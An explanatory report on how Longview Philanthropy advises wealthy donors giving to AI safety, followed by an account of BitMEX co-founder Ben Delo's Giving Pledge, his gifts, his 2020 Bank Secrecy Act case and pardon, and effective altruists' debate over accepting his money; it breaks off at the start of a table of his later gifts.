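# Ben Delo and other donors to AI safety through Longview Philanthropy

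## How a donor gives to AI safety through Longview

Longview Philanthropy is a non-profit that gives rich people free advice on their giving. Much of the money it guides goes to AI safety, which means research and policy work to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Natalie Cargill founded the group in London in 2018 as Effective Giving UK, and Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, was an early client. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Organizational Structure*, the present name covers an American public charity, Longview Philanthropy USA Inc., and its subsidiary, a British non-profit company.

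### The ideas behind the giving

Longview's approach comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to decide how to help others most. An effective altruist is supposed to compare causes first, then give where an extra pound would do the most good, even if the cause is unfamiliar. Most donors instead start with a charity they already care about.

Some members of the movement go further and choose their jobs this way. Earning to give means choosing a well-paid career in order to donate much of the income. For example, a graduate who might have worked for a charity becomes a trader and pays others to do the charity's work. People also use the phrase loosely for any rich donor in the movement, including those who made their money before they took up its ideas.

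Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. The argument is roughly that people who will live in a thousand years matter as much as people alive now, and that if humanity survives, there may be vastly more of them than of us, so even a slight change in their prospects matters a great deal. This leads to a concern with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential, because such a disaster would take away that whole future. Many longtermists count advanced AI among the most likely causes. Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking* lists equal concern for future generations first among the group's principles. A donor need not accept any of this to use the service, though. Another principle is that AI, pandemics and nuclear war also threaten people alive today.

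The Giving Pledge is a public promise by very rich people to give away at least half their wealth, during their lives or in their wills. Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started it in 2010. The pledge is not legally binding, and signatories choose their own causes and timing. According to Longview Philanthropy's *About* page, three of its donors signed the pledge after the group introduced them to it.

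### One gift, step by step

A hypothetical donor, a founder who has sold a software company, wants to give $2 million a year to AI safety. One of her gifts will be $600,000 to a team, also hypothetical, that tests new AI models for dangerous abilities.

She starts with a conversation, and what Longview offers her depends on how much she plans to give. Longview Philanthropy's *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future* sets the threshold for its full service at $1 million a year. Donors above that threshold get tailored education, grant recommendations and reports on what their grants achieved. She plans to give $2 million a year, so she qualifies.

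If she gave $150,000 a year, she would get a more limited service, which Longview Philanthropy announced in 2025 for people who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety and already understand the case for it. These donors get an introductory call with the chief executive or a member of the AI grantmaking staff, who tries to match them with grants that suit their interests, industry and country. They can see the AI team's top recommendations and give to a private fund. Longview also offers dinners and group sessions, and had already held one for finance professionals and another for employees of a technology company. It still works mainly with bigger donors, especially those rich enough to sign the Giving Pledge.

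Longview then educates the donor, which can take a while for someone at the founder's level. The founder may know software well but not know which think tanks matter in Washington, or whether a given line of safety research is likely to produce results. The entry *Longview Philanthropy* on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, lists a series of sessions with experts, residential summits and help with planning a strategy.

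Meanwhile the grantmaking staff draw up a long list of projects to consider funding, using their own research and a network of outside experts, and investigate the most promising in two stages. First they write down what they would need to know. For the testing team, that includes how good its leaders are, what its past work achieved, why the grant might fail, what harm it could do, and what would happen if Longview recommended nothing. Then they try to answer those questions, set a budget and make concrete predictions. A project goes forward only if at least two staff members think it exceptional.

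Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund*, examined how closely Longview's practice follows this description. He was evaluating the fund for Giving What We Can, a group that asks people to pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities. Longview gave him partial or full access to the reasoning behind six past grants or investigations, and some material on every grant from the fund. He was impressed. For one technical grant, Longview's staff had consulted two well-qualified independent advisers and the previous funder, and had made part of the money depend on the first year's results. Other files were less complete. One contained very little on how large the grant should be, and another contained only positive comments about the people involved.

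Townsend had a conflict of interest, which he discloses at the outset, because Giving What We Can had started the fund, asked Longview to run it and written its public reports. He also saw only one case in which a grant went unfunded after staff had considered it thoroughly. His report is decent evidence that the process exists and that careful people carry it out, but weak evidence about how often it stops a bad grant.

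The process may also have become faster since he looked. *US AI Policy Grantmaker*, a 2026 job advertisement from Longview Philanthropy, describes the group as scaling up rapidly and lists "very brief and rapid investigations and writeups where warranted" among the duties. The investigation behind the founder's $600,000 may have taken weeks or much less time.

If the testing team passes the review, the founder receives a written recommendation, which she is free to turn down. It opens with a summary of how the grant is supposed to do good, then sets out the main premises and the evidence for them. It must also include the strongest argument against the grant, numerical predictions, and a plan for tracking progress.

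If she approves, Longview carries out due diligence before any money moves. Staff look at how the organisation governs itself, confirm that it has registered with the right regulator, and ask about any big upcoming changes.

She can pay in several ways. If she has her own foundation, it can make the grant directly. She can also use a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a charity. She gives the money to that charity, usually taking the tax relief at that point, and later advises it where to send the money. Or she can pay into one of Longview's own funds, and Longview's grantmakers then choose the recipients. Longview Philanthropy's *AI Grantmaker (Generalist or US AI Policy)*, another job advertisement, confirms that Longview both recommends grants to donors and makes grants from funds it holds.

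Once the $600,000 arrives, the testing team signs a letter confirming receipt and agrees to answer later questions from the founder or Longview. Longview's staff check in regularly. They ask whether the grant has made the world better, how it has done against expectations, and whether they would make it again. A renewal requires a new investigation.

Longview told Townsend that staff checked their forecasts only when a grant came up for renewal, and that making forecasts was optional. He checked one older set of forecasts against public information and found that the recipient had done as well as Longview predicted, or better. That is encouraging, but one grant is not enough to establish a track record.

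### The funds, and what donors can see

Longview pools donations to AI safety mainly through the Frontier AI Fund, a private fund it opened in late 2024. Longview's staff decide where the money goes. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*, the fund supported 18 organisations working on research, engineering, communications, advocacy and field-building between December 2024 and September 2025. Another version of that page reports that the fund raised $20 million and paid out $11.1 million. The organisations therefore received about $617,000 each on average, and nearly $9 million had not yet been paid out.

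The page gives the number of recipients but not their names. Longview sends the reports on its private funds to donors and does not publish them. It says this lets it use the funds for "higher-variance, ambitious, or confidential projects". Higher-variance projects are more likely either to fail outright or to succeed in a big way. Giving What We Can's *Longview Philanthropy* has nearly the same explanation, with "large-scale" in place of "ambitious".

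It is easy to see why confidential projects would need privacy. A group that works on the security of AI companies, or talks quietly to officials, may not want its funding discussed in public. It is less clear why large or ambitious projects would need it. Perhaps staff take bigger risks when a failure will not embarrass them publicly, which would be a benefit, but outsiders then cannot learn from the failure. Someone considering a gift of more than $100,000 can ask for the Frontier AI Fund's first report before deciding, while researchers and journalists who cannot give that much have no comparable invitation.

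Until 2026, anyone could also give through the Emerging Challenges Fund, which Longview and Giving What We Can launched in August 2022 as the Longtermism Fund. In 2025 the fund took in $1.5 million from 2,171 donors and made six grants, which Longview described in a public annual report. The fund is now closing and takes no new donations. Only donations already in progress that reached Giving What We Can by 30 September 2026 count towards the last round of grants. In its closing notice, *Emerging Challenges Fund*, Longview says the fund has granted more than $3.5 million since 2022 for work on AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. It explains that running a public fund well across several causes takes sustained time, and that its own strength is advising major donors.

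Longview refers smaller donors to the Risks and Resilience Fund at Giving What We Can, but says it has not evaluated that fund in depth.

The Emerging Challenges Fund was always a small part of the money Longview Philanthropy directed. Late in 2025, Longview reported that it had directed over $50 million that year to more than 50 projects. That total includes money from Longview's funds and money that donors paid straight to recipients on its advice, and it covers nuclear weapons and other causes as well as AI. For AI alone, Longview had told job applicants that it expected to direct "tens of millions of dollars" in 2025. The $11.1 million from the Frontier AI Fund is a firmer figure than that loose forecast, but it leaves out any money donors gave directly.

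### Who pays for the advice

The founder pays nothing for all this because others cover the cost. The Forum's entry *Longview Philanthropy* lists Open Philanthropy, five named individuals, and several unnamed private philanthropists and foundations as funders of the group's operations. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the largest funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna.

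Open Philanthropy's contribution has grown quickly. Its *Longview Philanthropy — General Support* (2023) records four grants for operating costs, dated December 2023 and totaling about $4.0 million. A much larger grant for operating costs followed in October 2024. Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy General Support October 2024* (2024) put it at $15.2 million, and its grants database now lists it at just under $16.0 million. The database's ten entries for Longview total about $22.3 million, and the 2023 and 2024 operating grants make up roughly nine-tenths of that. The rest went to particular projects, such as $770,076 for work on AI policy at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

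Before Open Philanthropy became Longview's main backer, the Future Fund gave more. By July 2022 Longview had received $15 million from the Future Fund and $500,000 from Open Philanthropy, according to an older version of the Forum's entry, *Longview Philanthropy*. The Future Fund was the giving arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed that November.

Longview Philanthropy argues that donors have reason to use an adviser even though Open Philanthropy already employs a large staff to find good projects, because the largest donors leave gaps. It says that they are unlikely to fund some projects in full, that other projects can take money only from certain kinds of donor, such as people from a particular country, and that some would be healthier with several backers than with one. Longview argues that gifts which fill such gaps can be several times more valuable than further money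 from existing donors. The case for filling gaps is sensible, but the announcement gives no calculation to support the multiple, and Longview was inviting donors to use its service when it made the claim.

Townsend found that many grants from the Emerging Challenges Fund went to projects that would have got the money anyway, from Open Philanthropy or one of the donors Longview advises. If that were true of the founder's testing team, her $600,000 would free the same amount of another funder's money rather than buy extra testing, and the good it did would depend on what that funder paid for next. Townsend does not think this is necessarily bad, provided that funders coordinate well. He was confident that Longview talks to the others, but most of his evidence was indirect, and he had not checked detailed examples.

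## Ben Delo's pledge and his gifts up to 2020

### From BitMEX to effective altruism

Ben Delo is a British programmer who studied mathematics and computer science at Worcester College, Oxford. He worked as a software engineer at IBM, then built trading systems for a hedge fund and for JP Morgan in Hong Kong. In 2014 he left the bank and founded BitMEX with two Americans, Arthur Hayes and Samuel Reed.

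BitMEX let customers bet on the future price of bitcoin without trading bitcoin itself. It had almost no business in its first year, but that changed after the founders began to offer higher leverage, according to Hodgkinson (2025) in *Rebel with a cause*, a magazine profile. Leverage lets customers bet with much more than the money they put down. At 100 to 1, $1,000 controls $100,000 of bitcoin, so a 1% move in the price either doubles the customer's money or wipes it out. Delo also invented the "perpetual swap", a bet on the price with no end date, according to *Ben Delo*, the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences' profile of him as one of its trustees. Titcomb (2025), in *The British crypto billionaire funding free speech battles against the police*, puts BitMEX's trading volume in 2019 at $1 trillion, and Delo's share at 30% of a company worth $3.6 billion. His share was therefore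 worth about $1.1 billion on paper.

Marc Gunther's *Meet Ben Delo, the billionaire philanthropist who's trying to stop humanity from destroying itself* reports that Delo met William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, through a childhood friend. MacAskill then introduced him to Effective Giving UK, the group that became Longview. Delo told Gunther by email that he had been working with the group "for over a year". Gunther was writing around the end of May 2019, so the work must have begun by the spring of 2018, the year Cargill founded the group.

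Karnofsky (2019), who then ran Open Philanthropy, gives a slightly different account in *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo*. He calls Effective Giving UK Delo's first point of contact with the movement and does not mention MacAskill, though he may have meant the first organisation. He also credits the group with helping Delo settle on the long-term future as his top priority, so Delo seems to have worked out the reasons in his pledge letter partly with his advisers.

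Delo did not choose his career in order to donate, so he was not earning to give in the strict sense, only in the loose sense of being a rich donor in the effective altruism movement. At 16 he wrote down his ambitions to become a computer programmer, an internet entrepreneur and a millionaire. BitMEX was about four years old when, by Karnofsky's account, he first came across the movement. He already had a fortune when effective altruists persuaded him, and their career advice had no part in making it. He may have begun earning to give later, by staying at BitMEX to have more to give away. In a 2019 interview with Irish Tech News, *Ben Delo Signs The Giving Pledge To Donate Wealth*, he gave his priorities as scaling up his philanthropy and "building and growing my business", but he did not connect the two.

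### The argument of the pledge letter

Delo signed the Giving Pledge on 15 April 2019, and its organisers announced him and 18 other new signatories on 28 May. He also joined Giving What We Can. If his BitMEX stake made up most of his wealth, the Giving Pledge alone committed him to giving away more than $500 million.

In his *Pledge letter* of about five hundred words, Delo (2019) argues that the best use of his money is to protect future generations. He starts from the belief that all lives are valuable, including future ones. His argument depends on the stronger claim that a future life counts for as much as a present one, since a person could value future people and still put the living first. Karnofsky comes closer to this claim when he describes a belief that he and Delo share, that people have equal intrinsic value "regardless of the circumstances of their birth", which presumably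 include when they are born.

Delo writes that violence and extreme poverty have declined while prosperity, literacy and lifespans have grown, and that if this continues, "our descendants could outnumber us millions to one". That ratio depends on how long humanity lasts, not just on rising prosperity. Delo explained to the news site Vox, in remarks quoted by Celebrity Net Worth, that the Earth could stay habitable for another 500 million years. If the population kept its present size and everyone lived to 80, that would be enough time for about six million successive populations like today's. His arithmetic is therefore right, provided that humanity lasts for a good part of that time, since even a ratio of two million to one would take 160 million years.

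He next claims that this future is in unusual danger because, unlike our distant ancestors, we have technology that could cause human extinction. He mentions nuclear weapons and extreme climate change, then AI and synthetic biology, whose dangers he says lie ahead. He writes that humanity now has the power to destroy its future, but not necessarily the wisdom to use that power responsibly.

The last step is that people alive today can do something about it. Delo is "confident" of this, but he gives less support for it than for anything else in the letter. He says that there is some insight into which problems are most pressing and how to approach them, and that "we urgently need to know more". A sceptic could accept the earlier steps and still doubt that a donor's money would meaningfully change the odds of extinction.

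He also assumes, without arguing for it, that the danger will pass, since he writes of getting through "this critical period". If the chance of extinction were instead one in five in every century, forever, humanity would last only about four more centuries on average after surviving this one, and our descendants would never outnumber us by anything like millions to one. The case for acting now is much stronger if the risk is high today and very low later. Delo may have believed that the risk follows this pattern, but in the letter he says only that we "may be at a critical moment".

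He planned to fund work on particular threats, better coordination and decision-making, and research into which problems are most important. He expected some of it to fail. He also promised to keep an open mind, since there were probably promising causes that nobody had yet thought of. The publicity for the pledge went further and presented him as the first signatory to focus "exclusively" on the long-term future. He does not use the word "exclusively" in the letter.

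Delo mentions AI in only one sentence of the letter, where he writes that it and synthetic biology "will pose new and complex challenges". He does not explain what the challenges are. From the letter alone, he appears to be a donor concerned with catastrophes in general.

When Irish Tech News asked Delo about ethical guidelines for AI, he said his "key concern" was whether AI systems would reliably act in accordance with human values and interests, which researchers call the alignment problem. He thought society largely neglected it. To show why it mattered, he cited a 2017 survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at every task within 45 years. He said that if such systems were going to have that much influence, their goals had to match ours.

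The interviewer had raised the subject, so some of this emphasis came from the question. But Delo returned to AI unprompted when asked about the risks of blockchain, the technology behind his own business. He said that as far as he knew, blockchain posed no risk to humanity's future, and that he focused on technologies that could pose one, "such as misaligned artificial intelligence and engineered pandemics". AI seems to have been one of his two main worries by mid-2019, a bigger concern than a reader would guess from the letter.

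### The gifts on record

Much of what is public about Delo's early gifts comes from the publicity for his pledge. May (2019), in *Britain's youngest self-made billionaire joins the Giving Pledge*, reported the pledge for a fundraising news site, and FF News carried much of the same text. Gunther adds Decision Research, 80,000 Hours and Worcester College, but he describes the other recipients in nearly the same words as those articles, so he is probably not an independent source for those gifts. The evidence is better for three recipients that have acknowledged the money themselves: 80,000 Hours in *Our donors*, the Legal Priorities Project in its launch announcement, and Worcester College, Oxford, in *Ben Delo gives £5 million to Worcester* (2018).

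| Recipient | Purpose | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | Research on how to design safe and beneficial AI systems | By May 2019 | Not public |
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, with the Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | Preventing global pandemics and limiting their harm | By May 2019 | Not public |
| Forethought Foundation | Seed money for research on how best to influence the long-term future | 2018 | Not public |
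| Decision Research | A project on understanding the potential effects of nuclear weapons | By mid-2019 | Not public |
| 80,000 Hours | Advice on careers that address the world's most pressing problems | Before 2020 | £400,000 to £1 million |
| Legal Priorities Project | Legal research on protecting future generations | Two rounds, between late 2018 and 2020 | Not public |
| Worcester College, Oxford | Two teaching fellowships and a research fund | October 2018 | £5 million |

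Only the gift to the Center for Human-Compatible AI went directly and entirely to AI safety. The center, at the University of California, Berkeley, does technical research and aims to shift AI research as a whole towards provably beneficial systems. Its main funder is Open Philanthropy, which had given it over $17.1 million by June 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*. That entry doesn't give the size of Delo's gift, which could have been anywhere from a few thousand dollars to a few million.

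The largest AI safety grant publicly linked to Delo included none of his money. MIRI, a research institute in Berkeley, announced $7.7 million from Open Philanthropy "in partnership with Ben Delo" (MIRI, 2020). Open Philanthropy dropped the partnership after US authorities charged him in 2020, and Open Philanthropy's main funders paid the full amount.

Part of the money for the Legal Priorities Project also counts as AI safety. Researchers from Harvard founded the group and raised both rounds from Delo "at the advice of Effective Giving", which makes this the clearest case before 2020 of a gift that Longview brought about. When the project launched in 2020, the governance of advanced AI was one of its four areas, alongside synthetic biology, extreme climate change and the design of institutions. AI was also only one of several topics in its first research agenda. Open Philanthropy later paid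 $75,000 for a summer fellowship in law and AI, and the group is now called the Institute for Law & AI. Kiely describes its work as research and advice on the legal challenges of AI in the fundraising page *Join William to support Institute for Law & AI*.

Delo's support for 80,000 Hours is less directly connected to AI safety. He met Rob Wiblin, the host of its podcast, in late 2018 or early 2019 and agreed to fund the group. Wiblin told Gunther he expected a new major donor to let effective altruists expand some projects faster, such as building the movement or reducing existential risks. Some people who take career advice from 80,000 Hours go on to work in AI safety, but nobody could say what share of Delo's money led to this. He gave between 1% and 2% of the roughly £45 million that 80,000 Hours had received by January 2026.

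MacAskill, who introduced Delo to his adviser, founded the Forethought Foundation and, as *Q and A with Will MacAskill* mentions, co-founded 80,000 Hours. Delo then funded both groups. His publicity disclosed MacAskill's role at Forethought, and it is natural for a new donor to back people he knows and admires. Still, an independent opinion would have been especially useful for these two gifts, and it is unclear whether Effective Giving gave one.

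Delo's pledge letter mentioned climate change, but up to 2020 he made no known gift for climate work alone. The closest was his funding for the Legal Priorities Project. Inside Philanthropy's *A Young Cryptocurrency Billionaire Turns to Philanthropy, Zeroing in on Catastrophic Threats* welcomed the letter's mention of climate change, because effective altruists had mostly given the issue a low priority, and asked whether donors like Delo might change that.

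The gift to Worcester College is by far the largest whose amount is public. It pays for two fellowships, one in mathematics named after Delo and one in computer science named after his old tutor, Bernard Sufrin. A research fund honours Tony Corner, the college's first mathematics tutor. According to Hodgkinson, Delo gave the college half of the first large dividend that BitMEX paid him, which would make the dividend about £10 million. He thanked the college for teaching that had "laid the path to my success". Most donors give for reasons like this, but effective altruists try not to. Delo had already been working with Effective Giving for some months when he made the gift.

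The public figures add up to between £5.4 million and £6 million, and Worcester College received more than four-fifths of that. None of the rest went directly to AI safety. The five undisclosed gifts could completely change this breakdown, since any one of them might be large.

### People alive today

Gunther expected Delo's choice of cause to be controversial, even among effective altruists, because it seems to rest on some questionable beliefs. One is that people not yet born matter as much as people alive now. Another is that a tiny chance of securing the future does more good than a much better chance of saving lives or relieving suffering today. He wrote that some would say Delo should at least give some of his wealth to people who are suffering now.

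Whether money does more good in AI safety or in a health charity can depend on whether future people count, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that $5 million would save 1,000 lives through a health charity, and that the same money spent on AI safety would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. If only the roughly eight billion people alive today count, the safety work saves eight lives on average, far fewer than the health charity. If there will also be a million future people for each person alive, which is less than Delo had in mind, and they count too, the safety work saves eight million lives on average. It would still save more than the health charity unless its effect on the risk were smaller than about one in eight trillion. Nobody can measure effects that small, or tell one in a billion from one in eight trillion, so it would be easy to reach almost any answer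 by choosing the figure.

In *Q and A with Will MacAskill*, MacAskill responds to the first belief by arguing that we should not discount future generations, because their welfare matters as much as ours. When Delo funded the Forethought Foundation, MacAskill added that almost everyone who will ever live is probably still to come, yet almost all academic research and policy advice concerns the near term. The first few million pounds in a neglected field may achieve a lot. This is a fair reason to look at the field, but it does not address the tiny probabilities.

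Inside Philanthropy offers another defence, which does not depend on enormous numbers and comes from *Just Giving*, a book by the Stanford political scientist Rob Reich. Elected governments tend to favour what their citizens want now, which Reich calls "presentist bias", and businesses have to satisfy their current customers and shareholders. Foundations do not answer to voters, customers or shareholders, so they are well placed to take long-term risks that others avoid. Gunther concedes much the same point. But it does not settle the matter in Delo's favour, because the world's poorest people, like future generations, have no vote in Britain or America and depend partly on private donors.

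Longtermists can also reply that a catastrophe would kill people who are alive now. The best example is Delo's pandemic gift, which a donor with no interest in the distant future could also have made, since Covid-19 spread around the world less than a year after his pledge became public. For AI safety, the reply works only if the money reduces the risk enough. In the invented example, $5 million would have to lower the risk of extinction by one in eight million to match the health charity, counting only people alive now. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how far a given sum reduces the risk, and neither Delo nor Gunther offers an estimate.

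The £5 million for Worcester College, Oxford, went to people alive today, but Gunther's critics of longtermism would hardly have chosen the college's tutors and students. The argument in Delo's pledge letter does not lead to them either.

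## The 2020 charges, the cancelled partnership and Delo's giving since

### The partnership with Open Philanthropy

In November 2019, about five months after the publicity for his pledge, Delo agreed to let Open Philanthropy give away some of his money. Karnofsky announced that the amount would start "in the $5 million per year range". Open Philanthropy would choose the recipients as part of its longtermist grantmaking, which covered risks from advanced AI, pandemics and other global catastrophes, as well as much of its support for effective altruism. Karnofsky did not say how much would go to AI. His three examples of longtermist grants were the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Future of Humanity Institute, all of which Delo had already supported.

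Giving $5 million a year was a cautious start for someone so rich. At that rate, Delo would have needed more than a century to give away half of his stake in BitMEX, if it was worth $1.1 billion. Karnofsky described the sum as what Delo would give while getting started, so both sides presumably expected it to grow.

Effective Giving, which later became Longview, initiated the arrangement and helped set it up. Longview now advises donors to look for projects that the largest funders leave short of money, and Delo would have done nearly the opposite by adding to the largest funder's own budget. The arrangement still made some sense in 2019, because Delo was new to the field, his advisers had been in business for less than two years, and Open Philanthropy already knew many of the organisations worth funding.

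In a correction above Karnofsky's announcement, Open Philanthropy says it dropped the partnership after Delo was charged and "has never received any funding" from him. Before it learned of the charges, it had told a few recipients that Delo was paying for part of their grants, expecting his money to follow. Moskovitz and Tuna ended up paying for everything. MIRI, which had credited the partnership for its $7.7 million, was presumably one of those recipients.

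The recipients lost no money on these grants. Moskovitz and Tuna had less left for other projects, though the correction does not include the amount they had to cover. A recipient could also have thanked Delo in good faith for money he had not paid.

### The charges, the plea and the pardon

US authorities brought a criminal case and a civil case against Delo on 1 October 2020. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced the criminal charges against him, his co-founders Hayes and Reed, and Gregory Dwyer, BitMEX's first employee, in *Founders And Executives Of Off-Shore Cryptocurrency Derivatives Exchange Charged* (2020). Each man faced one count of violating the Bank Secrecy Act and one of conspiring to violate it, and each count carried a maximum of five years in prison.

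The Bank Secrecy Act requires financial businesses to guard against money laundering. BitMEX's parent companies were in the Seychelles, but according to a U.S. Department of Justice charging document, the law applied because BitMEX served thousands of customers in the United States. That made it a "futures commission merchant", roughly a firm that takes orders for futures and holds customers' money. Such a firm must run an anti-money-laundering programme, which includes finding out who its customers are. Prosecutors alleged that the four men had known this since at least September 2015 and had chosen to ignore it.

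The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives in the United States, brought the civil case. It accused BitMEX's owners of running an unregistered trading platform and failing to make the required checks. According to the CFTC (2020), customers had deposited bitcoin worth over $11 billion with BitMEX, which had earned over $1 billion in fees.

Delo pleaded guilty on 24 February 2022 to one count of wilfully failing to establish an anti-money-laundering programme. In *Founders Of Cryptocurrency Exchange Plead Guilty To Bank Secrecy Act Violations* (2022), the U.S. Attorney's Office says that BitMEX filed no suspicious activity reports between 2014 and September 2020, even after Hayes heard allegations in 2018 that someone was using the exchange to launder the proceeds of a hack. The office also says that Delo let one customer in the United States keep trading because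 the customer was "famous in Bitcoin", and changed the company's internal record to show a different country. Delo did not plead guilty to laundering money himself or to stealing from customers, and this mattered when charities had to decide what to think of his gifts.

Judge John Koeltl sentenced Delo on 15 June 2022 to 30 months' probation. According to The Wall Street Journal's *BitMEX Co-Founder Sentenced to Probation on U.S. Compliance Charge* (2022), prosecutors had wanted a prison sentence but conceded that this would be unfair because the judge had given Hayes only house arrest. Delo's lawyer called the offence a "criminal compliance failure" and said Delo had personally banned hundreds of users with links to the United States. Delo told the judge he regretted not acting sooner: "It was a terrible decision." His spokesperson said Delo looked forward to returning to his philanthropic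 work, according to The Block's *BitMEX co-founder Benjamin Delo sentenced to 30 months probation without home confinement*.

Delo probably paid $10 million in total, though the official documents could suggest $20 million. He agreed to a $10 million criminal fine in his plea deal, and the CFTC's *Federal Court Orders BitMEX's Three Co-Founders to Pay* (2022) reports a $10 million civil penalty. But the Wall Street Journal describes a single $10 million penalty under a deal with both the prosecutors and the regulator, and the official record of his sentence shows no separate fine.

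The U.S. Department of Justice's *Clemency Grants by President Donald J. Trump (2025-Present)* (2025) lists Delo's pardon on 27 March 2025. Trump pardoned Hayes, Reed, Dwyer and the company behind BitMEX on the same day. Delo's probation should have ended in December 2024, so he had already served his sentence. In December 2025 he told Titcomb that he was very grateful for the pardon. His account of the offence was very different from what he had told the judge. He called it a "non crime", said that he and his partners "ran our business very straight", and blamed regulators who did not understand what they were doing.

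### New checks on donors

Julia Wise told readers of the Effective Altruism Forum about the case on 2 October 2020, the day after the news broke, in *Charges against BitMEX and cofounders* (Wise 2020). She was writing for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that was then also the legal entity for 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can, the Forethought Foundation and EA Funds. Delo had given to two of these, 80,000 Hours and the Forethought Foundation. Wise wrote that CEA, Effective Giving and 80,000 Hours had learned of the charges from the first news reports.

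On 17 February 2021 she posted an update from CEA's operations staff. An outside firm was now researching every donor who gave more than $20,000 a year, and a company called TRM Labs was tracing all cryptocurrency gifts back to their origins. BitMEX had failed to make similar checks on its customers. Lawyers were helping CEA write a policy for all donors and donations. The rules covered every organisation inside the charity.

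The Forum user Larks asked the next day whether these checks would have stopped CEA from taking Delo's money. Wise replied on 22 February that she was asking the operations staff, but she did not address the question in her longer comment three days later. The checks probably would not have stopped CEA. Tracing coins can show that they were once stolen, but Delo's money came from a well-known exchange that he ran openly. A background check before October 2020 would have found that the exchange was in a lightly regulated industry, but no public charges.

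Larks also doubted that the checks were worth the staff time, the legal fees and the annoyance to donors. Wise gave CEA's reasons on 25 February. She wrote that many of the steps went beyond what the law required, but many potential donors were making money in cryptocurrency and other new fields where society had not yet worked out the rules. She worried about a norm that it doesn't matter how people make their money as long as they donate it, which would be especially dangerous in a movement that had encouraged people to earn to give.

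In support, Wise cited advice from 80,000 Hours against taking harmful jobs in order to donate. Larks replied the same day that the advice rested on a mistake. It put the average social cost of a finance job at $42,000 a year, but the calculation it drew on applied that figure only to the most harmful tenth of jobs. Averaged over everyone in finance, the cost was $4,200, and even this left out the benefits of banks and markets. If Larks was right, Wise's example is weaker, but CEA could still want to know where its money came from.

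### Whether to take the money

Wise did not say in the thread whether CEA would refuse Delo's money in future. Cullen O'Keefe argued on 18 February 2021 that CEA should not refuse it. He disclosed that he sat on the board of the Legal Priorities Project, which Delo had funded, and he wrote in a personal capacity.

O'Keefe thought that effective altruist charities should keep Delo as a donor even if he was guilty of everything in the charges. If $3,000 saves a life through the charities that GiveWell recommends as the most cost-effective, refusing $3,000 would have to do enough good to make up for a lost life. He found that very implausible. At the same rate, $5 million would save nearly 1,700 lives. The calculation depends on what the donor would otherwise do with the money, as O'Keefe partly recognised. Delo had already promised to give away half his fortune, so some of the money that one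 charity refused might have gone to another.

He also argued that the law is an imperfect guide to morality, especially when an act is wrong only because it is illegal, and that people who have done wrong should still be free to do good. On 20 February he added that Delo's alleged conduct was no worse than things effective altruists tolerate in one another, such as a lifetime of eating factory-farmed meat.

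O'Keefe listed five reasons why a charity might still refuse:

- The gift could bring bad publicity.
- It could distort the charity's incentives or culture.
- It could help the donor to whitewash past deeds.
- It could be "blood money".
- A court could later cancel the gift, for instance as a fraudulent transfer.

He proposed anonymity as the answer to most of these concerns. If the public never learns who gave the money, the charity risks less bad press and the gift does not improve the donor's reputation. If the staff who set priorities also don't know, they cannot change those priorities to please the donor. He was less sure what to do about blood money, but he thought a charity could reasonably assume that an anonymous gift did not come from a terrible crime. He also doubted that leaving a bad person with more money would help anyone. He did not settle whether the risk of a court cancelling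 the gift was a problem, because he was not an expert on it.

Max Daniel replied later that day. O'Keefe had made him somewhat more open to accepting anonymous gifts, but he doubted that charities could keep such secrets from their own leaders. Senior staff usually handle relations with the biggest donors, and they also influence strategy. They need to know about large donors to manage the charity's risks, so there would be constant pressure to break any rule that hid donors' identities from them.

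Outsiders would also have no easy way to check whether the donor had influence. When Daniel hears that a charity has taken a lot of money from someone, he assumes the donor has influence over it, and the charity would need to spend time and perhaps reveal confidential information to convince him otherwise. To explain how the damage spreads, he gave the example of an AI safety organisation that needs good relations with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. If DeepMind was likely to object to the donor, even a person who had no objection might think the organisation had blundered.

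Daniel's best point was that a secret gift can give the donor leverage over the charity. If admitting to the gift would hurt the charity, the donor can threaten to reveal it, which wouldn't work if the gift were already public. The donor can do this even if nobody at the charity knows who gave the money, because the donor still knows.

In Wise's thread, Hauke Hillebrandt objected on 18 February that using the stakes of effective altruist work to excuse "potentially bad stuff" was a slippery slope and "a bit fanatic", and he wanted principles that would apply to any charity. Another user, Pablo, pointed out the same day that anonymity can cause a scandal of its own. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig had made a similar case for anonymity about Jeffrey Epstein's gifts to the MIT Media Lab, and the public response, as Pablo remembered it, was overwhelmingly negative. O'Keefe replied on 20 February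 that Epstein's conduct was in a completely different moral category from what Delo was accused of, and that the Media Lab's director had known who the donor was.

On 20 February O'Keefe also passed on a reason he had missed, which is that a charity may need to check that nobody is using it to launder money, particularly if, like CEA, it distributes donations to others. This is a serious difficulty for his proposal, because a charity can hardly check where a gift came from without someone learning who gave it. An adviser such as Longview could keep the donor's name from the recipient, but the recipient would then have to trust the adviser's checks. Anonymity also came too late for Delo's existing gifts, which his own publicity had announced.

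On 8 March 2021 O'Keefe wrote that a conversation he could not say much about had persuaded him that CEA was "doing the right thing here". His change of mind is some evidence in CEA's favour, because he had argued the other side in public and his own organisation had taken Delo's money. But it gives other people no argument to examine, and he may have learned something about the law or this case that would not apply to the next donor.

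### What Delo has funded since

Since 2020, Delo has given much larger sums than any made public for his earlier gifts. The main gifts since then appear below. A matched sum is money he has promised to pay only as other donors contribute.

| Date | Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | King's College London | Training for civil servants from the Commonwealth and British Overseas Territories | Not reported |
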